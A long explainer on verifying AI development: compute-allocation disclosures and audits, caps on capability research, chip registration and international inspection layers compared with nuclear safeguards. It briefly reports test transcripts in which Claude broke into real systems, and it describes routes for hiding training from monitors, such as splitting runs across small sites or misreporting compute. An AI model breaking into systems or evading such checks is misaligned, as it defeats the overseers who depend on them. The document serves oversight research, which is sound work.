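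Each method also relies on an answer, a record or a machine that the provider has made available, so none of them would find a second model running elsewhere. Confirming that every ChatGPT customer was getting the stated model would not have revealed the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. To rule out unreported models, a checker would need a full account of what the company's chips were doing and, in an agreement between states, a way to search for undeclared sites.

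A match also doesn't show that the tests were accurate. If testers failed to elicit a dangerous ability, the matching model that customers use has it too. The tested model may not be the final one, either. AISI's results for Mythos 5.2, for example, came from a pre-release version. A hash can show that two versions differ but not by how much, because it changes completely whether a developer adjusts one weight or retrains the whole model. Testers would have to examine the final weights, or at least repeat enough of their tests to find out whether the changes mattered.

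## Accounting for how a company uses its chips

A developer uses very little of its computing to train its finished models. Suppose a company has a million chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, and each sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, for a total of about 1.3×10^28 operations a year. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, which is more than most of the Claude models Kaplan described, would use less than 1% of that. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments, producing training data and powering the AI agents that help with research. A check on finished models would reveal almost none of this other use.

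Compute accounting means recording what a set of AI chips did and checking the record. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the aspects of AI development that outsiders can already verify or could soon.

### Why pacing depends on every chip

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for pacing AI development, short of switching the chips off, needs an account of how a company uses its chips. A company could follow a rule on the chips that auditors watch and break it on others. Auditors therefore have to establish that the chips they can see did what the company says, and that the company has no others.

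This applies even to rules that do not mention compute, such as Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model to improve later ones. IT之家 reports that Kaplan also favours such a wait. To check that a company is waiting, an auditor must confirm that none of its internal jobs use the new model, which requires a complete list of those jobs. Similarly, if a rule requires agents to run under monitoring, an auditor cannot confirm that all of them do if some run on machines that nobody has listed.

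Lifland also wants to slow research as well as training runs. If a company is barred from training a larger model but can keep improving its methods, it builds up a software overhang, a stock of improvements it has not yet used. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, a company that waited a year and then trained with the same amount of compute would get a model that would have needed six times as much compute a year earlier. Progress could jump when the wait ended, and in the meantime somebody could steal the new methods.

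Recent experience at Anthropic supports the emphasis on research. According to the website Globaia, METR's investigation there ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's recent acceleration. An inspector who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed the acceleration.

### From a log to a published account

Lifland calls the remedy Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. A company regularly reports what share of its compute went to each purpose, and an independent auditor checks the report. A week after Lifland's article, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how this could work.

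The company starts by logging every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time, and the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). For a research job, the log also records the owner, the code, the data, any agent that started the job, and any further jobs that the job started. Recording these links is important because agents now start a lot of work themselves. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. For a customer's request, the log records the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the exchange is later used in training.

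The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100. The conversion rate can matter a lot. Suppose a company uses 900,000 H100s for other purposes and 100,000 newer chips for research that makes models more capable. If each newer chip counts as 1.5 H100s, this research takes 14% of the company's compute. If each counts as 2.5, it takes 22%. A company could honestly use either rate, because a chip's advantage depends on the task and on the precision of the numbers. Dean and Larsen therefore ask companies to publish the rates they use.

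Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Capability work includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal inference that supports these.

The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, held as spares or not yet in service. Without this estimate, the logged uses would not add up to the total compute of the chips the company owns or rents.

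Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with the method, the likely error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. They want companies to disclose this information where a false statement has consequences. The disclosure could start as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial filings or a dedicated law. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide work from them, but Dean and Larsen expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to want the company to check them carefully.

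### The example allocation

Dean and Larsen illustrate the disclosure with two invented allocations, one for a company that is racing and one for a company that has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, with no later use in training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with later use in training | 2% | 1% |
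| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

The captions list capability work in the first allocation as both 64% and 66%. The higher figure includes the 2% of compute that serves customers but also produces training material. One caption includes that 2% in the 19% for customers, which would make the total only 98%. In the second allocation, the captions list 19% for capability research and 20% for all capability work, so the 1% in the table is the difference.

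Much of the compute moved out of research goes to customers. This would meet one of Fist and colleagues' conditions for policy on automated research, that it slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally speed it up.

### A 15% cap and a year's delay

Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting capability work to 15% of a company's compute, which is stricter than their example of 20%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (extremely fast progress driven by AI research on AI) by one year. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to introduce stricter controls. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

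A simple calculation gives a similar delay. A company that cuts research from 66% to 15% of its compute keeps about 23% of its research compute. If its total compute also grows fourfold a year, the rate Josh You gives for spending in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, its research compute will take about 13 months to return to the old level, and will stay about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap.

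The delay depends heavily on that growth rate. It would be more than two years if compute doubled each year, and about eight months if it grew tenfold. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that each advance in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a company that gives up a large share loses less ground than one might expect. The calculation leaves out researchers, data and AI labour, all of which a company could use to make up for some of the missing compute. It also treats the cap as a permanent percentage. A cap on the absolute number of chip-hours would cause a longer delay, because research compute could not grow with the company.

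### How much a 6% error could hide

All of this assumes the published figures are accurate. Dean and Larsen think the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They list ways a company could do so, then argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. That figure is their estimate of what a strong audit could achieve, not a measured result.

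For a large company, 6% is a great deal of compute. A million H100-class chips supply 336 million chip-hours in two weeks (1,000,000 × 24 × 14). An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it performs 4×10^14. Over the two weeks, the company has

336,000,000 × 3,600 × 4×10^14 ≈ 4.8×10^26 FLOP

One percent of this is 4.8×10^24 FLOP, and 6% is 2.9×10^25, nearly three times the EU's threshold for a model. The unverified 6% would add up to 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, after about seven weeks. A million chips is realistic. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the compute Anthropic has had at roughly that of 1.2 million H100s.

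The amount looks just as large in dollars. According to You, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Six percent of that is nearly $600 million, more than the $433 million the company spent in all of 2023.

The effect on the pace of research is much smaller. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability work might be using 21%. In the calculation above, this would shorten the delay from about 13 months to about 10. An audit with this error could therefore confirm that a company had slowed down substantially, but not that it had trained no secret model. Ruling out a secret model would depend on whether the error came from small mistakes across thousands of jobs or from one large misreported job.

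Idle chips present a similar problem. Their 7% share in the example is larger than the entire claimed error, so an auditor would need evidence that they were really idle.

### What thirty projects would catch

To help outsiders judge the classification, each disclosure would describe about 30 projects, drawn at random from those the company did not count as capability work. A project that used twice as much compute would be twice as likely to appear. If the company has misdescribed 5% of the compute in this group, the sample has a 79% chance of including at least one misdescribed project (1 − 0.95^30).

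If the sample covers only research, the check is fairly sensitive. Other research uses 11% of compute in the paced example, so 5% of it is only about 0.55% of the company's total. That is roughly 2.7×10^24 FLOP over two weeks, about a tenth of the compute that a 6% error could hide.

Reviewers still have to recognise a misdescribed project when they see one. A description might be accurate but omit the most important result, or a reviewer might not know that a technique also makes models more capable. If reviewers recognise only half the misdescribed projects they see, the chance of exposing at least one falls to 53%. If the problem continued and a new sample were disclosed every two weeks, the chance would reach 95% after four disclosures. The sample cannot reveal work that was never logged, so auditors also need an independent count of the company's chips.

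### Research that serves both purposes

The hardest decision is what to count as capability work. Suppose researchers teach a model to notice its own mistakes. This could keep it from deleting a customer's files and also make it a better programmer. Dean and Larsen first define capability work as anything with a positive effect on capabilities, which would include this project. Later they describe non-capability research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, which leaves room to argue about how much is minimal. They say the exact definition matters little, as long as a company cannot use work outside the category to make large gains in capability.

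Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition under which a limit on capability work would slow progress even if companies relabel or adjust their projects to avoid the limit. They also want it to be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify a given project, even if they disagree about how useful the project is.

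Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all of these requirements. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition because they want companies to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because they think public access to models spreads power and informs people about what the models can do. When in doubt, they would count a project as capability work, since wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than exempting one that speeds up AI progress. They would not worry much about projects that use little compute. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development.

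A strict definition could discourage some of the safety research that pacing is supposed to make time for. Under a 15% cap, a safety project that also improves the model would compete for compute with projects that only improve the model, and a company might choose the more profitable ones. A looser definition would protect the safety project but give companies a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work. The strict definition still seems better for an agreement between rivals, who are unlikely to trust one another's descriptions.

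A rule could avoid the problem by ignoring the purpose of research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggested that companies could be required to spend all their compute on inference for customers during a temporary pause. Auditors would then have to distinguish inference for customers from everything else, which is easier than distinguishing one kind of research from another. But the rule would also stop safety research that needs a lot of compute.

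### Customer data that auditors may not read

It can also be hard to distinguish serving customers from other uses. Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the AI company keeps no record of what they write or what the model answers. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log for these customers would still include the account, the model and the number of tokens, but no transcript.

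An auditor could use these records to check whether the reported amount of compute is plausible. Producing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, so a model with 400 billion active parameters needs roughly 8×10^23 operations to produce a trillion tokens. If the company reported ten times as much compute for the same work, it would have to explain the difference. The auditor could also confirm that the customer exists and pays its bills.

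None of this would show what the customer did with the model. A company that designs medicines and one that does AI research could leave very similar records. This gap would matter more under pacing, because customers use about half of all compute in the paced example and about a fifth in the other.

Auditors would get better evidence from reading the transcripts, but this would break promises to customers, some of whom handle medical or legal secrets. Anthropic is testing a system that runs automated checks on records that large customers keep themselves. A similar system could report how much of a customer's use was AI research without showing anyone the text, but auditors would have to trust the classifier and the customer's records.

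### Anthropic's own measurements

No frontier developer has published a full allocation of this kind, but Anthropic has released part of one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people and monitoring systems oversee its agents, and how the company allocates compute.

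The compute figures come from a single week, 13 to 20 July. Soni reports that safety received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, and that within the research AI carried out, the share was about 12%. According to Infobae, safety work included alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and evaluations. The two percentages imply that AI-driven research used no more than about half of all research compute that week. If it had used more, its safety work alone would have used more than 6% of the total.

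Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen's first definition is stricter because it counts a project as capability work if it improves capability at all, so Anthropic's safety share might be lower under that definition. If 6% of a company's research compute served only safety and another 10% served mainly safety but also improved its models, the company could report a safety share of either 6% or 16%, depending on the definition, while describing every job accurately.

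The share is close to that in Dean and Larsen's unpaced example, where other research takes 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, or about 6%. In their paced example, it takes 11 of 30, or about 37%. But Anthropic's percentages leave out the compute used to serve customers, so they do not show whether the company would meet a 15% cap.

A single week is also a small sample. If safety work stayed the same but a large training run doubled the compute used for research, the safety share would fall from 6% to 3%. The share is also a poor measure of effort, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The July figure is useful mainly as a baseline for later weeks, if Anthropic keeps its definitions the same.

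The automation figure is based on different evidence. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from tasks done without AI to tasks AI does without any human involvement. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of research work at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

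Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work. The rise is probably too large to come from the ratings alone, but the exact percentage is less certain. METR's investigation comes closer to measuring how much AI sped up the research. Globaia reports that METR attributes about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3-fold or as high as threefold.

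Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measurements, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could make the compute figures much more informative by choosing the weeks themselves and including all of the company's chips. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together, and an agreement would also give the company more reason to make them look good.

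## Verifying an agreement between states

A regulator that finds a gap in a company's compute records can demand an explanation and fine the company if it doesn't get one. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, neither could do that to the other. Each would want to keep its models, data and military work secret from inspectors, and each would suspect the other of having undeclared chips.

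*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the AI work a state declares matches its description and follows the rules. They must also check that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres.

Suppose an agreement bars states from widely deploying a frontier model before testing whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors at a declared data centre would identify the model trained on its chips and confirm the model's test results. A state could pass both checks and still train an untested model somewhere else.

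Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but did not detect the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

### Checking work without seeing it

An inspector who can read a model's weights can also steal them. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a trusted cluster, a small group of AI chips at a site that both states have secured. The inspected state would submit the records of a job the inspectors picked, and the cluster would rerun part of it and output only a yes or no.

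The Institute for Progress describes another option, in which a trusted AI system would read the sensitive material, report only something like "the agreement was not breached", and then wipe its memory. Both governments would have to trust the same model, which may be harder than trusting the same building.

A state could also misuse monitoring equipment to steal from another state or switch off its chips. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), a second-hand account, links China's distrust of Western verification technology to a 2025 dispute in which China rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large-scale computing, vet the devices thoroughly, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips.

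### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues conclude from existing research and 18 expert interviews that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer, once complete, could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it observes | What the inspecting state must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of what it ran | The chip's makers, and its resistance to tampering | Common in ordinary security, but not yet strong enough against a state |
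| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The taps, and the cluster that analyses the data | Early pilots |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements such as power use | The sensors, and the cluster that reruns declared work | Technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | That staff can report safely and truthfully | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What staff say when inspectors question them | That people who lie will give themselves away | Could start soon |
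| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Its own agencies | Already in use |

Chip security features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error because they give the most direct view of what a chip does. They build on the same secure hardware as attestation. However, chips that a state gets from a rival's suppliers may contain a backdoor. Inspectors could scan a chip and compare its layout with the published design, but researchers still need a reliable way to do this. Many existing chips may also be too insecure and need replacing.

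Network taps avoid some of this because inspectors can attach them to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A tap copies that traffic, and a trusted cluster checks whether the traffic fits the declared job. A tap is much simpler than an AI chip, so both states can examine it more thoroughly.

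Analog sensors give inspectors less detail about each job but help them check the total. Inspectors first rerun samples of the declared work to confirm that the records are genuine. They then estimate how much power all the declared work should have used. If the estimate is 60 megawatts and the meters show 80, the records are incomplete. Inspectors also need to know how efficiently the chips could have done the declared work, because a state could exaggerate how much computing a job needs and hide another job in the difference.

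The other three layers need no new technology, but they work only if enough people know about a violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is then 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. AI agents already do a large share of the research at frontier developers, so a secret project may need fewer people each year.

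Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's permission, and their targets include people and places that inspectors never see. But a government may be unable to prove what it has learned without exposing its sources.

Several layers of verification protect best if they fail for different reasons. If six layers each have a 50% chance of missing a violation and fail independently, all six will miss it 1.6% of the time. But taps and sensors may depend on the same trusted cluster, and whistleblowing and interviews could both fail if everyone involved is loyal. If the six layers are only as good as three independent ones, the chance of missing a violation rises to 12.5%. The remaining 87.5% chance of detection could still deter rivals who expect years of competition, but perhaps not a state that expects one secret model to give it a decisive lead.

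Inspectors may not need to find the violation itself. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a state is hiding something if it refuses to cooperate. An AI agreement could also make refusal itself a breach.

### Registering and locating chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips first, because they expect hidden data centres to be hard to find. Each state would register its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none are removed. States could do this with existing technology, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in.

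Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a state registers a million chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and then moves 8,000 of them to a secret site, where they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a year. If inspectors asked to see 373 registered chips chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.992^373). They would need serial numbers that are hard to forge, and quick enough access that the state could not bring the missing chips back in time.

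Future chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a message to the chip and time its signed reply. A reply that arrives within four milliseconds of the server's message must come from less than about 600 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Delaying the reply can make the chip appear farther away, but not closer. The method would reveal only a general location, and if someone extracted the chip's secret signing key, another device could answer in its place.

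Neither method can detect unregistered chips. To find those, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The number of chips made should equal the number in the registry plus the number that owners have destroyed. If the world's factories had made ten million H100-class chips, a 1% error in the records would leave 100,000 missing, enough for about 12 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. A state that makes its own chips would have to open its factories to inspectors as well as its data centres.

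A plan in the United Arab Emirates may be an early trial of chip tracking. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reports that the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a voluntary plan in February to secure its advanced American chips. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, said the plan would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users to assure the United States that nobody was accessing the chips improperly. This could test the technology but not the politics of an agreement between rivals, because G42 wants to keep buying American chips and so has a reason to cooperate.

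IFP also recommends that American intelligence agencies look for foreign chips that no government has declared. They could combine supply-chain records with human sources, intercepted communications, satellite images and infrared sensors, which detect heat. Finding a data centre this way would not show what its chips were doing.

### Training at many small sites

Once inspectors have located the chips, Scher and Thiergart would exclude those that cannot support a large training run and monitor the rest. They might exclude chips because of their type or because there are too few in one place. At the remaining sites, inspectors would verify enough of the declared work to show that the unverified chip-hours could not add up to a violation.

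Baker and colleagues' system identifies models, data and code, so it could verify many different rules. Scher and Thiergart's system needs less information because inspectors only have to rule out one large training run. It would therefore miss progress that comes mainly from reinforcement learning or inference, unless the agreement limited those too.

Excluding small sites works only if developers can't combine them. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, and that a state would have good reason to try this if an agreement banned large runs. The 8,000 chips in the example above could be spread across 80 sites of 100 chips each. Each site would use roughly 140 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images.

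One possible defence is to limit how much data can enter or leave each group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. A token of text takes up only a few bytes, so a connection of 10 megabits per second could carry more than 100,000 tokens a second to customers. Training a model across groups would require sending far more data. For a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 800 gigabytes and would take more than seven days to send. A training run that exchanged updates 100,000 times would take about 2,000 years.

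Better methods of distributed training could weaken this defence by exchanging data less often and in compressed form. If they reduced the traffic 5,000-fold without harming the model, sending the data would take only about five months. Inspectors would have to tighten the limit as these methods improved, and at some point the limit would also interfere with ordinary customers.

In October 2026, a group of more than two dozen researchers proposed making exclusion permanent by changing the chips. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher in the group, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. For perhaps ten years, every chip they made would be inference-only, meaning it would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires. The chips could also block unapproved models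 from running.

This would greatly reduce the number of new chips inspectors had to monitor, but governments would still need to deal with the millions of training chips already in use. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, which a developer could perhaps run on inference-only chips, keeping its remaining training chips for updating the weights.

### Comparison with nuclear safeguards

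Nuclear safeguards are the checks that IAEA inspectors use to detect whether a state has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA measures diversion in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, the kind that most power reactors use.

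Inspectors look for missing material by material accounting:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors measure 546, then 4 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is half a significant quantity. The inspectors must then judge whether measurement error could explain the difference.

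Compute accounting uses a similar balance:

chip-hours unaccounted for = chip-hours available − verified work − verified idle time

If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, one "significant quantity" of compute is about 69 million hours on an H100-class chip. A million such chips provide almost 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, or about 126 significant quantities. To rule out one illegal training run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of those chip-hours.

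Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large plants, where a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year handles 1,000 "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms each. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material, and AI inspectors would need similar tools.

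The comparison with nuclear agreements works best for physical inputs. Advanced chips, like plutonium and enriched uranium, are scarce, countable and difficult to make. But inspectors who miss a stock of plutonium on one visit can measure it on the next, while computing time that has already been used leaves them only records to examine.

Nuclear material emits radiation that inspectors can measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. Both missiles had the same first stage, so inspectors distinguished them by measuring their neutron radiation. A model's weights and code emit no comparable signal, and the same chips can train a banned model one day and serve ordinary customers the next.

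A single missed violation could also do more harm under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. A state that diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium has enough for roughly one bomb, and must divert more to build another. But once a state has secretly trained a model, it can copy the weights as often as it likes and run them wherever it has enough chips.

Finally, physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If it falls sixfold a year, as estimated, then within two years the number of chips needed to produce a given model in a year would drop from 8,000 to about 220. Baker and colleagues examine verification only for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. To keep a limit verifiable, states would probably have to slow research into more efficient training as well as the training itself.

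### Prototypes and funding

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the recomputation method of Karvonen and colleagues, on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory so that no hidden program remains there.

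The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team decides how to attack the equipment and publishes its results, including failures. Free Times describes Lucid's product as software in a chip's secure hardware that gives outsiders yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the chip is training a model. Lucid's system cannot detect training at a hidden site.

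These projects are small. A rack holds dozens of chips, while a frontier developer may use a million. One particularly promising device is a secure processor that monitors an AI chip and controls which other chips it can connect to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test this device in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years later, the builders are still running pilots, but IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide have worked on the problem, even by optimistic measures.

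IFP observed in August 2026 that no organisation was responsible for having verification technology ready if governments suddenly needed it. It recommended a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would decide which claims to verify and by when, award grants, and build a data centre where outsiders could verify all the work. The government research funders DARPA and the National Science Foundation would run their own programmes. DARPA's predecessor ran a similar programme, Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

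Shared equipment is another priority. A single rack can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions, which a frontier developer can easily afford but most university laboratories cannot. IFP wants industry to lend or donate much of this equipment.

IFP's most useful idea may be a competition in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements and catch each other cheating. Each team would get a small cluster, run real AI work on it and make agreements with the other teams. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The results would include detection rates against people trying hard to cheat, which the field largely lacks.

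### Positions of the United States, China and Britain

According to Free Times, the US government thinks verification tools are too immature to support a treaty. Its recent diplomacy has focused on agreements that need little verification. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The proposal left out export controls on chips, and China had not yet said whether it would accept. Each country would report its own incidents, so the other would not need to inspect anything, but it couldn't tell whether it had heard about every incident.

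President Trump and President Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that they signed nothing. The status of the talks was also unclear because China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States had made no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

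In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side explained how this would work. Verifying the agreement would be extremely hard because the taps and power meters that can monitor a training run cannot show whether an officer genuinely considered a computer's recommendation before approving an attack.

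China has more experience than the United States in subjecting AI companies to official checks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's system of compulsory registration and testing for models, which regulators built over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. This experience could make it easier for China to compile the records that an agreement requires. But requiring companies to report to their own government is very different from admitting foreign inspectors.

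Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The independent checks come closest to verification, but governments would still have to agree on who does the checking and what access they get.

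Researchers from the three countries have gone into more detail than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper of 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn general goals into specific claims that the other side can check. They divide the methods into oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They also want both countries to trust the research behind these tools, which would help with China's objection to Western technology.

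### Whether verification is ready

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could begin with simple methods. Inspectors would work inside laboratories and data centres, examining hardware, studying digital records and questioning staff, much as they do at banks and nuclear power plants. This access could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. The claim is plausible for sites inspectors know about, but the approach depends on rival states accepting very intrusive inspections.

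Jeremie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risks for the US government, is less confident. He told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to confirm that China had stopped. He considers a formal treaty unrealistic because the Senate would have to ratify it, and expects the two presidents to make an emergency deal after an AI disaster. Such a deal would have to rely on verification tools that already exist.

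The forum user David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty that stopped training today would probably require governments to shut data centres down and check them with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. IFP similarly warns that without such tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

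Both sides can be right because they have different agreements in mind. A rough assessment of four kinds of agreement, based on the tools available in late 2026, looks like this:

| Agreement | What inspectors must establish | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about AI incidents | Very little | Yes |
| Closure of large AI data centres | That known sites are off and no large ones are hidden | Mostly |
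| Ban on large training runs, with other AI work allowed | What the chips at every sizeable site are doing | Only with very intrusive inspections |
| Limits on AI research | Which experiments improve capabilities, and whether any are missing from the records | No |

The agreements that would cost the economy least are therefore the hardest to verify. Shutting down every large data centre would be relatively easy to verify, but it would take away services that more than a billion people use, so governments are unlikely to accept it except in an emergency.

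This is a reason to delay signing an ambitious agreement, but not to delay talks. Amodo says it needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, since some tools can verify only one kind of claim. If governments wait for finished tools before they discuss what to verify, engineers may build the wrong ones. Chip registration should come early in any talks because the number of chips that inspectors would later have to trace grows every month.

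## Auditors and evaluators inside companies

Someone has to read internal documents and question the people involved to learn whether a company's staff followed its safety procedures, what they left out of a published report, or why its leaders accepted a risk. A chip inventory can show how much computing the company has, and attestation can show which weights it ran, but neither provides this information.

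In the Hugging Face incident, an early warning sign inside OpenAI never reached the people who later handled the security response. The failure was in communication between employees, so no test of the model would have revealed it.

Evidence from accounting also suggests that staff are a valuable source. In 2024, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of fraud inside organisations and found that tips had exposed 43% of them and external audits only 3%. The comparison is a little unfair to external auditors, who mainly check accounts for errors. Still, an auditor who never talks to staff will probably miss a lot.

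Preparing records for an outsider can expose mistakes too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff realised that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and no further case of similar severity turned up.

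Outsiders can read only a small share of the transcripts themselves. Six evaluators who each read 100 transcripts a day for 250 days a year would need about 61 years to read all 9.2 million. So evaluators have to rely on samples or on AI models, which may be the company's own.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors take more on trust in some audits than in others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear to readers.

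| Level | How the auditor works | What the result can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best practice of early 2026, and the suggested minimum for frontier AI |
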